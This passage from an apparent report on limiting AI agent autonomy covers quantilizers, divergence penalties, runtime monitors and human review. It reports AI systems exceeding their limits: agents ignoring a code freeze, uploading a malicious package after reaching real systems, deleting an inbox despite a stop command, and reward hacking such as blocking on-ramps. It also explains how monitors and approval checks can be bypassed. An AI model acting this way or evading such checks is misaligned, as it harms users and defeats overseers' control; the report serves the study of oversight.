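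A quantilizer caps P/R at 1/q for every single output, while the KL penalty limits only an average of its logarithm. Suppose a reference model produces a certain worthless output once in a billion attempts. A trained model produces it once in a thousand and otherwise behaves the same. Three measures of the difference give very different results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.013 |
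| Chi-squared divergence (average of P/R, minus 1) | About 1,000 |
| Largest value of P/R | 1,000,000 |

The change increases the KL penalty only slightly. If the faulty score gives the worthless output a million points, the average score rises by about 1,000, so training strongly favors the change. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could produce that output at most once in 100 million attempts.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a score is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model stays as close to zero as one likes. If errors cause the heavy tail, the model can do this while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty on KL divergence makes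 the model more useful without limit. They find a similar difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a very high threshold, so satisficing doesn't avoid the problem.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which score text, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for overrated text but found none worth exploiting. The best example raised the score only slightly and was so improbable that using it even 1% of the time would have led to a very large KL penalty. But their reassuring result about light tails assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and they think real errors probably are related to it. They also think future scores could have heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

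In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose penalizing Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to all three in the table. At order 1 it equals KL divergence, at order 2 it depends only on the chi-squared divergence, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. They prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, limiting a higher-order divergence keeps the average score finite where limiting KL does not. In their experiments, penalizing higher-order divergences also kept the training score closer to a more reliable score.

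### Measuring distance over a whole run

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend chi-squared divergence, but they use it to compare how often two agents end up in each situation and take each action there, which they call the occupancy measure. The usual penalty compares the choices the agents would make in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the reference agent at each step stayed close to it by the usual measure, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

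They assume that the proxy score has a correlation r with true performance under the reference agent's behavior, and measure improvements in standard deviations of that behavior. They then prove that

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true improvement is at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

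The researchers trained agents on a faulty score in five simulated settings. The table shows median true performance (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands:

| Setting | Reference agent | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
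| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every agent without a penalty did worse than the reference agent it was meant to improve on. In the traffic simulation, where the score was average speed, the agent without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the best strength for each one. An operator who can't measure true performance would have to guess that strength.

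The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge once developers train agents that use tools over many turns, for much the same reason that a quantilizer's guarantee weakens over five steps.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training projects from 2025 that improved models' reasoning without it. The paper also argues that improving a faulty score is a more direct remedy than the penalty, which only makes the model optimize that score within a smaller region.

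Dandapanthula and colleagues propose doing this by asking experts to label outputs that harder optimization might favor, instead of typical ones, and using the labels to correct the judge before training. In their simple model, using typical outputs would require on the order of 1/ε times as many labels, because bad outputs are rare among them. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, their method reduced reward hacking, while correcting the judge with typical outputs left it in place.

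### Aspirations instead of a maximum

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Heitzig and colleagues give the agent acceptable ranges for several quantities instead of a quantity to maximize. The agent has to bring the expected totals within those ranges. The company might ask the accounts agent to collect $80,000 to $100,000 and send 60 to 100 emails. As it works, the agent adjusts its targets for the remaining steps so that it can still meet the overall ranges. Many plans usually qualify, so the agent can choose among them by safety criteria.

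Armstrong's objection applies less strongly to this agent than to a simple satisficer because the agent's ranges have upper limits. Building a helper that collected as much money as possible would usually be a failure, since the helper would overshoot the range. But the ranges apply to expected totals. A plan with an even chance of collecting nothing or $180,000 has an expected total of $90,000, which qualifies even though neither outcome is acceptable. The company would need to add a limit on risk, and it would still have to think of every quantity that matters.

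### Whether mild optimization costs too much

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that satisficers and quantilizers are practical. They accept the intuition that finding a reward hack takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. But they object that such conservative optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, including the harmless parts, and they don't expect the safety to be worth the lost performance. They are more hopeful about another limit on optimization, myopic training with approval.

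Their objection is a prediction, since they also note that most of these methods are untested in frontier systems. It also depends on how one measures performance. A limit always lowers the best score an agent can reach, but if the score is faulty, true performance can rise. In all of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings, agents with suitable penalties far outperformed those without. If the score is reliable, as when a program can check the answer to a math problem, a limit mostly hinders the agent. This may be why developers could drop the KL penalty when training models to reason with rule-based rewards. The accounts agent's score is much less reliable, so that agent has more to gain from a limit.

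The restriction can apply to only part of what the agent does. MIRI describes a variant by Taylor in which a quantilizer must have low impact only in a restricted domain. The accounts agent could optimize freely when it schedules its own work and quantilize when it writes to customers or issues credit.

However, an advocate of risk-averse AI, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A risk-averse AI values each further gain less than the last, so it prefers a safe, modest result to a gamble on a huge one. Unlike a quantilizer, it still maximizes expected utility, and developers know much more about how to train maximizers.

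### Compared with autonomy levels and side-effect penalties

Mild optimization doesn't make an agent stop for review. A quantilizing accounts agent can work through all 200 steps by itself, and Feng and colleagues' scale would put it at L5, the same level as a maximizer that runs unattended. The quantilizer's guarantee also applies to each choice separately, so the risk grows with the volume of work. A clerk who sends 10 messages a day has an expected daily cost of $1,000. An agent that sends 10,000 a day with q = 0.1 could have an expected daily cost of $10 million, even though each message meets the bound.

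Mild optimization also doesn't limit side effects directly. If clerks delete the archive in one cleanup job out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may delete it in one out of 100. A side-effect penalty would count against the deletion even if clerks did it every day. But the penalty may miss a threatening email, which a quantilizer won't send if no clerk ever would. A designer could combine the two by subtracting the penalty from the score before the quantilizer ranks its options.

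The penalty depends on a good baseline, and the quantilizer depends on a good trusted distribution. Clerks' messages are trustworthy partly because of what the clerks knew when they sent them. An offer to waive a late fee may be sensible for a customer the clerk has just spoken to and a mistake for the next one. A model trained on the messages alone could miss that difference. It could also give some probability to messages that no clerk would send, and a hard search would find those first. A very accurate model can leave the quantilizer little room to improve on the clerk. If the model is nearly certain what a clerk would write, its distribution has almost no entropy, and the best 10% consists mostly of the message the clerk would have sent anyway.

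## Which limits software can enforce

A company can write any of these limits into its agent's instructions, but an agent can ignore instructions, as Replit's did during the code freeze. A limit is firmer if a runtime monitor, a program outside the agent, checks each step and can block it. Even a well-programmed monitor can't enforce some limits, because the agent's steps don't contain the information needed to check them.

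### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program run and halt it. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, because the monitor doesn't see other runs the program might have had.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't wait to find out.
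3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. One example is "Send no messages after reading a file", which a monitor can enforce by recording whether the program has read a file. "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" isn't a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the service might still come. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after a payment, but it can't make the seller deliver.

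*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this analysis to gates that allow, block or replace an agent's tool calls before they take effect. For example, a gate can't enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because nobody can take the payment back if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. The company can instead enforce a rule that approval comes before payment, which amounts to adding a review point.

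Even for a safety property, the monitor must detect every relevant step, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor has to recognize them all. For the accounts agent, these ways would include any script that sends mail.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies rules about sets of runs, which it calls hyperproperties. A limit on the average response time within each run is an ordinary rule. A limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. For some hyperproperties, a few runs are enough to expose a violation. An evaluator can check these by running several copies of the system side by side and treating them as one larger system, but a monitor that sees only one run can't.

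*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. The same slots are free in two runs, but one of the busy slots is a confidential interview in one run and an ordinary meeting in the other. If the assistant offers different free slots in the two runs, the secret has influenced its offer, although each offer is acceptable by itself. The paper proves that a monitor that checks each run separately can't catch any violations of this kind without also raising false alarms. Nine language models approved almost every action when shown each one separately, but flagged the problem when shown both runs. None of the six commercial or research guardrails that the paper surveys compares runs.

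Comparing runs is less conclusive for agents that behave partly at random, because two runs may differ by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that comparing many runs of such an agent gives only statistical evidence.

### Applying the theory to each limit

"At most k steps since the last approval" is a safety property, since step k + 1 is a violation that nothing can repair. The monitor needs only one counter:

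1. Start the counter at 0.
2. Reset it to 0 whenever a person approves the work.
3. Before each step, hold the agent if the counter has reached k. Otherwise, add 1 and let the step through.

The agent must not be able to change the counter or issue approvals to itself. How well the limit works also depends on how a step is defined, since an agent can put many actions into one script.

Time limits need more careful wording. Schneider notes that a monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time. A monitor can enforce "no new step more than ten minutes after the last approval" by blocking the step, but it can't enforce "a clerk reviews the work every ten minutes" because it can't make the clerk do the review.

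A fixed order of tools is also a safety property, but a limit on discretion in bits is not, because entropy depends on how likely the agent was to choose something else, and a run contains only what it chose. The company can enforce a stricter rule instead. If the monitor allows only two tools at each step, the entropy of the agent's tool choice can't exceed 1 bit per step, whatever the probabilities. Schneider notes that a stricter rule can also forbid harmless runs.

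A low-impact limit with an inaction baseline compares what happened when the agent ran with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A program can simulate the second case in a gridworld, but nobody can rerun a day in an accounts office without the agent. A monitor could check a starting-state baseline, which requires only a snapshot, but it would also count other people's changes and halt the agent because a clerk had recorded some payments. It is more practical to block specific changes, such as deletions, unless someone has authorized them.

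Quantilizing limits the probability of each action, and a single action doesn't show how probable it was. In the earlier example, clerks cancel 2% of overdue invoices, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cancel up to 20%. One canceled invoice is consistent with a 2% rate, a 20% rate or an agent that cancels everything. If the agent cancels 20 of 40 invoices, the company has good evidence of a violation, since a 20% rate would produce at least that many only about once in 46,000 jobs. But by then the company has lost the money on those 20 invoices.

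A list of permitted messages doesn't solve this problem. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random, which satisfies the rule that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret breaks the rule, even though the first program could have produced the same output. Similarly, an agent that cancels every invoice sends only a message that clerks sometimes send.

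The company can still build quantilizing into the system by keeping the sampler outside the model. The model would only score the candidate messages, and an ordinary program would do the rest, including making the random pick and sending the message. If the model has no other way to send messages, it can't bypass the limit, so nobody has to detect violations. The company can set N in best-of-N sampling the same way. It can't do this for a penalty on KL divergence during training, because only the trainer can apply one.

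Planning horizon is the hardest of these limits to enforce from outside. An agent that repairs the invoice template for next year's customers takes the same steps as one that repairs it for the next invoice. The difference lies in the model's training and internal activity. A monitor can block the agent from scheduling anything for later, which prevents some long-term plans but doesn't shorten the agent's planning horizon.

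In the table, the trainer is whoever trains the model, and the deployer is whoever gives it tools and puts it to work:

| Limit | What a check requires | Who can enforce it | Substitute that a monitor can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most k steps since the last approval | The current run | Runtime monitor | None needed |
| Fixed order of tools | The current run | Deployer or runtime monitor | None needed |
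| Discretion in bits | Probabilities of the choices not made | Nobody, from one run | A maximum number of tools per step |
| Low impact compared with inaction | A run without the agent | Trainer, through a penalty; deployer, where a simulation exists | No deletions without approval |
| Quantilizing | Probabilities of all the possible actions | Deployer, by running the sampler | A maximum number of cancellations per job |
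| KL penalty | The model's probabilities during training | Trainer | None close to it |
| Planning horizon | Training and internal activity | Trainer, and only in part | No actions scheduled for later |

### Caps, pauses and rule languages

The simplest mechanisms are counters, which let a monitor cap an agent's steps, running time, spending or computing. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a benchmark of long programming tasks in which attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens (fragments of text). No configuration in the initial study solved more than 30% of the tasks on its first try. A spending cap would limit the cost of failed attempts, but it would also cut off some that were about to succeed.

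Ray's example of a cap limits the total amount transferred to any one recipient per day. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the counter over the limit. He shows that rules whose counters only rise, which cover most caps, quotas and rate limits, are also tractable to analyze in advance. For policies with two counters that can fall as well as rise, no program can determine in every case whether the policy is trivial.

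Rule languages let a deployer combine such conditions without rewriting the agent. AgentSpec is one of the best known. Rules in systems of this kind typically have a trigger, a condition and a response. For the accounts agent, one rule might be:

- **Trigger:** the agent calls the credit-note tool.
- **Condition:** the credit exceeds $500, or would bring the customer's total for the day above $1,000.
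- **Response:** hold the call until the clerk decides.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose declaring all such limits in one specification for a whole application. It would list the application's agents, tools, data sources, human checkpoints and permitted behavior. Software outside the agents would enforce the specification, so enforcement wouldn't depend on any agent restraining itself. Their prototype demonstrates selected parts of the design.

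The checks themselves take little time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rule-triggered blocking adds milliseconds per rule. If each check took 5 milliseconds, testing 20 rules at each of the 200 steps in the invoice job would add 20 seconds. Forced pauses take far longer because a person has to respond. Bhati proposes treating reviewers' attention as a budget, alongside money and reliability, and allocating autonomy to each task accordingly. He presents this as an idea for others to validate.

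Blocking some actions can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested fixed checks that run before each action, using a benchmark that scores the final state of the data. The checks raised both task success and safety because they stopped actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

Whether a rule works can depend on what it checks. Pandey and colleagues tested an open-weights agent (one whose model anyone can download) and found that in 22 of 60 runs, it made disclosures that were each permitted but together exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that kept track of the disclosures eliminated the failures. The second guard needed only a record of earlier disclosures, because this kind of violation can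 be detected within a single run.

Rules about content are less dependable than rules about numbers. A monitor can count emails exactly, but it needs a judge, usually another model, to decide whether an email is threatening, and that judge makes mistakes. Ray shows that for a given amount of information there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, which no combination of judges can beat. A company can always meet a target for missed violations by blocking everything, so a certificate that reports only missed violations can be worthless.

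Attackers also make limits harder to enforce. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used recorded attacks to test rules about the order, timing and data of tool calls. Richer rules can better distinguish harmful from harmless behavior, but they depend on content that an attacker may be able to write. For example, a rule that allows email only to addresses in the customer file is of little use if an attacker can add an address to the file.

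Recorded runs also can't fully predict how a monitor will perform, because an agent may react to being blocked. If the monitor refuses a credit note, the agent might ask the clerk, give up or try to change the ledger with a script. Ray proves that logs from an agent without a monitor aren't always enough to work out the trade-off once the monitor is in place. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentSpec and two similar systems, Agent-C and ProbGuard, as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but notes that their guarantees cover only the next step or a short horizon.

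### How developers limit their agents

The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed use several of these controls:

| Control | Developers who described it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Predetermined actions, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on whether the agent completed its task correctly | 14 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
| Confirmation, approval or revision by a person | 7 |
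| Narrower or easier goals | 5 |
| Timeouts | 3 |

The counts probably understate how common the controls are, because each developer analyzed the controls for a single risk. The counts still suggest that developers reduce discretion more readily than they add review points. The developer who had replaced a keyword search with a more adaptable agent now runs that agent as a "predefined workflow".

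Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. Many of the controls rely on language models, for example to judge another agent's output, and one developer described this as adding "another point of failure". Other developers had written their access rules into the agent's prompt, where the agent could violate them. A counter in ordinary code has neither problem. Twelve developers also described a trade-off between controls and performance, and 22 mentioned the cost of building and maintaining the controls.

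### Why caps on each agent don't bound a group

Suppose the company splits the invoice work between two agents and caps each at 20 steps between approvals. The first agent takes 20 steps and leaves a request in a shared queue. The second picks up the request and takes another 20. The job has now run for 40 steps without approval, although neither agent has exceeded its cap. With five agents, it could run for 100 steps.

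In Schneider's theory, several monitors working together enforce all of their separate rules. But limiting each agent to 20 steps doesn't limit the whole job to 20 steps. The job-wide limit is also a safety property, so one monitor can enforce it by counting all the agents' steps together. That monitor has to see every agent, which may be impossible if some of them belong to other companies.

Permissions can combine in a similar way. Parisel models this with an influence graph, in which each agent is a point and arrows show which agents could influence which others. An arrow from one agent to another requires two things:

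1. The first agent can write to something that the second can read, or the two can message each other.
2. Their actions span a large enough distance in the organization.

Parisel measures the distance between actions on a tree of the company's departments. Two actions on different resources are 2^−(2D+1) apart, where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. He multiplies this distance by up to 2 for sensitive actions. In his example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1, and the sensitivity multiplier is 1.75, so a sensitive finance action and a sensitive engineering action are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. He sets the threshold for an arrow at that distance and allows any two actions within one agent's reach to be at most 0.5 apart.

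One agent in the example can make entries in the wire-transfer system and in a queue of signing authorizations. A second agent can read that queue and a release manifest in engineering. The widest distance across everything each agent can do, directly or through the other, is about 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5. But entries in the queue can authorize access to the manifest, so the first agent can both influence the second and authorize its access. Parisel's method flags the pair, while the agents' individual limits would not. The flag is a reason to review the setup, not evidence that the agents have colluded.

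He calls everything an agent can do directly or through others its "effective autonomy", and the rule that limits it "least autonomy". In this report's terms, effective autonomy is access combined across agents. The model doesn't represent time, the order of steps or conditional approvals, so the result would be the same if a clerk had to approve every entry in the queue. A company can use the model to find where a shared monitor or a review point might be useful, but not to measure how much the agents do without a person.

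### When the access limit fails

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

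Feng and colleagues consider full autonomy more defensible in closed environments, but these incidents show how much that argument depends on the environment staying closed. A configuration error can leave a contained agent with both high access and high autonomy without anyone deciding to allow it. Limits on autonomy could then serve as a second barrier, because a cap on unreviewed steps works the same way in real and simulated environments.

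A step cap alone might not have helped much, since uploading a package can take a single step. Requiring approval before the agent publishes anything or contacts a new system would be a better barrier. But a tester who also believed that the systems were simulated might well have approved the upload. The tester would need independent information to decide differently from the agent, such as a record of the real network destinations from a monitor outside the test environment.

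An instruction to stop at any sign of a real system would be weaker still, because it relies on the same judgment that failed in these tests. The approval rule and the access limit should also have separate configurations, or one mistake could remove both.

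## Human review as a limit

A tester who approved the upload in Anthropic's misconfigured test would have followed the approval rule without preventing anything. A review point reduces an agent's autonomy only if the reviewer's decision can change what happens next, even though any review point shortens the agent's unreviewed run on paper. The reviewer has to see the action before it takes effect, have the knowledge and time to judge it, and be able to block it through software that enforces her decision. She also has to refuse when she should. A company can test this by slipping in actions she ought to refuse and measuring her catch rate, the share of them she stops.

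### Checkpoints and escalation

Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of involving a person. A checkpoint pauses the agent at a fixed step, however good or bad its work looks. With escalation, the agent decides when to ask, for example because its confidence is low or its inputs contradict each other. In one of their worked examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but as the classifier became more accurate, they left out that checkpoint and referred only low-confidence items to an expert.

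Escalation saves a lot of work, but it leaves the agent partly in control of the limit. Suppose the accounts agent drafts 100 credit notes, five of them wrong, and refers the ten it is least sure about. If only two of the wrong ones are among those ten, the clerk never sees the other three, however careful she is. A checkpoint would show her all five. Software can enforce the confidence threshold, but the confidence score comes from a model, which can give a wrong credit note a high score.

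Checkpoints can't cover every case in which developers want an agent to pause. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which a checkpoint can ensure. But 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous, and nobody can say in advance at which step that will happen, so the agent has to detect the ambiguity itself. The developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may not detect that it should ask.

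### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is stronger evidence of carelessness, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

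Planted errors are better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to no review. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result as an argument for replacing manual approval.

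People did much better in a shorter and simpler task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They read plain-language descriptions and finished in minutes, so they had little time to tire. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes, since many users wouldn't mind an assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight.

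Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their rate of blocking overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the software referred to them.

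Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so review may be weakest where the agent has the most freedom. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what has changed, tended to review four types of action more closely. These findings are correlations based on self-reports.

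Careless approvals can also expand access. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a tool learned to stop asking because a tired user kept approving its requests, it would then have permanent permission.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

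The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) does not necessarily contradict this. It found that wrong AI advice overturned a pathologist's correct judgment in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include all the cases in which the advice was right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 physicians, shows how much the denominator matters. An AI assistant raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians gave up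 the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they were right at first and the assistant was wrong. That is 35% of the cases in which they needed to resist the advice, but only 2% of all 736 decisions.

Physicians who thought a citation supported the assistant's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a persuasive justification attached to an agent's request could make the clerk worse at catching mistakes.

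Human reviewers miss many errors even without an AI's advice or a stream of prompts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes three trials that planted errors in manuscripts sent to scientific reviewers. On average, the reviewers found two of eight weaknesses in one trial, about a third of ten major errors in another, and 2.6 of nine errors in the third. Short training packages helped only modestly.

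A company can use the catch rate to correct the count of unreviewed steps. If the clerk reviews the accounts agent's work every five steps and is equally likely to catch an existing error each time, catching it takes an average of 1 ÷ catch rate reviews. That is about 8 steps at a catch rate of 59.6% and about 37 steps at 13.6%, although the log shows a review every five. The real figures are probably higher, because a clerk who has overlooked an error once is likely to overlook it again.

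### Twenty agents need twenty reviewers

The number of reviewers a company needs is

agents × requests per hour × minutes per decision ÷ 60

If 20 agents each request approval 30 times an hour and each decision takes two minutes, the company needs 20 × 30 × 2 ÷ 60 = 20 full-time reviewers, or one per agent. In practice, 20 would be too few, because they would have no slack for breaks or for several requests arriving at once. Keeping them busy 80% of the time would take 25. A single reviewer would have six seconds per request.

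She could spend two minutes on each decision if only 5% of the requests reached her, but then something else has to choose the 5%. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this choice with a reviewer who gets tired. She judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, after which her reliability drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. A program scores 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to her:

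| Reviews before she tires | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending her everything is less safe than sending her a selection. Turan acknowledges that this follows largely from his assumption about how people tire, and the high failure rates reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. Anthropic's testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, but they started at 17%, not 100%.

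### The "Minimal Oversight" model

*Minimal Oversight* offers a formula for allocating scarce oversight. It divides an agent's work into kinds of task. For each kind, σ is the share the agent gets right before anyone corrects it, and α is the share of that work the company hands to the agent under review. The model minimizes the total burden of oversight,

Σ α² ÷ √(σ(1 − σ))

while requiring that Σ ασ, the work done correctly, reaches a target. The square means that concentrating oversight in one place becomes increasingly expensive. The solution is

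α* = min(α_max, (λ/2) × σ × √(σ(1 − σ)))

where α_max is the most the company is willing to delegate, and λ is just high enough to meet the target. The allocation is highest for work the agent gets right 75% of the time:

| Share right before correction (σ) | Allocation, relative to the highest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 30% |

The reasoning is that reviewers have to redo most of very weak work and rarely find anything to fix in very strong work. That is sensible advice about where to use reviewers' time, but α is defined as a share of delegated work. Under that definition, the company would delegate less than a third as much of the work its agent does almost perfectly as of the work the agent gets wrong a quarter of the time. The formula also has no term for how bad an error would be, so it gives the same result for a credit note and a reminder if the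 agent handles both equally well.

A simpler result in the paper is more useful. If reviewers check K of every N outputs and catch a share c of the errors in them, the final quality is σ + (1 − σ) × c × K/N. To reach a required quality p, they must therefore check at least

K/N ≥ (p − σ) ÷ ((1 − σ) × c)

In the paper's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the target is 80%, so reviewers have to check at least 85% of the work. Suppose the accounts agent handles 90% of invoices correctly and the company wants 95%. A clerk who catches 60% of errors has to review 83% of the invoices. A clerk who catches 13.6% can't reach the target, because reviewing every invoice would raise the share handled correctly to only 91.4%.

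The paper also describes "masking", in which good reviewers hide how weak an agent is. If the agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, about 90% of the finished work will be correct. A company that relied on that figure might remove the reviewers, and accuracy would then fall to 67%. The company should therefore record the agent's accuracy before correction, especially if it plans to replace a checkpoint with escalation.

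Another formula estimates how long a system can run before someone has to intervene, by dividing its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. For a reconstructed software workflow, this gives 0.064 ÷ 0.012, or about 5.3 time units. In simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%.

The model assumes that every output is simply right or wrong, that errors at different stages are independent, and that agents don't adapt to their reviewers. Its tests are mostly simulations built on the same assumptions, and they don't compare it with strong alternatives. It also assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share of the errors in the work they review, which conflicts with the evidence on fatigue. If a clerk catches 60% of the errors in the invoices she reviews when she reviews half of them, but only 25% when she reviews them all, then reviewing every invoice lowers the share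 of all errors she catches from 30% to 25%.

### Approving every action or being able to intervene

Anthropic argued in its field study that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety, and that people mainly need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concluded from the 93% approval rate that human approval isn't working as designed. One alternative is to approve a plan instead of each action. Anthropic lets users review and edit Claude's full plan before it starts, and they can still stop it along the way.

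The ability to intervene helps little if the damage is quick. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Intervention works only if somebody is watching, the harm unfolds slowly enough, and the stop command doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. One person can't watch 20 agents that closely. Approving a plan doesn't solve this either, because an agent can depart from its plan.

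Per-action approval also did best of the three arrangements in Yan's experiment, so it is sometimes a meaningful check. The bigger problem is the time it takes. At two minutes a decision, the clerk would need 400 minutes to approve all 200 steps of the invoice job, as long as she would need to do the 40 invoices herself at ten minutes each.

The company can reduce the time spent on approvals by requiring them only for actions that are hard to undo and relying on its ability to intervene in the rest. If the job involves six credit notes, approving them takes 12 minutes, and a clerk who sees only six requests is more likely to read them.

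### AI reviewers

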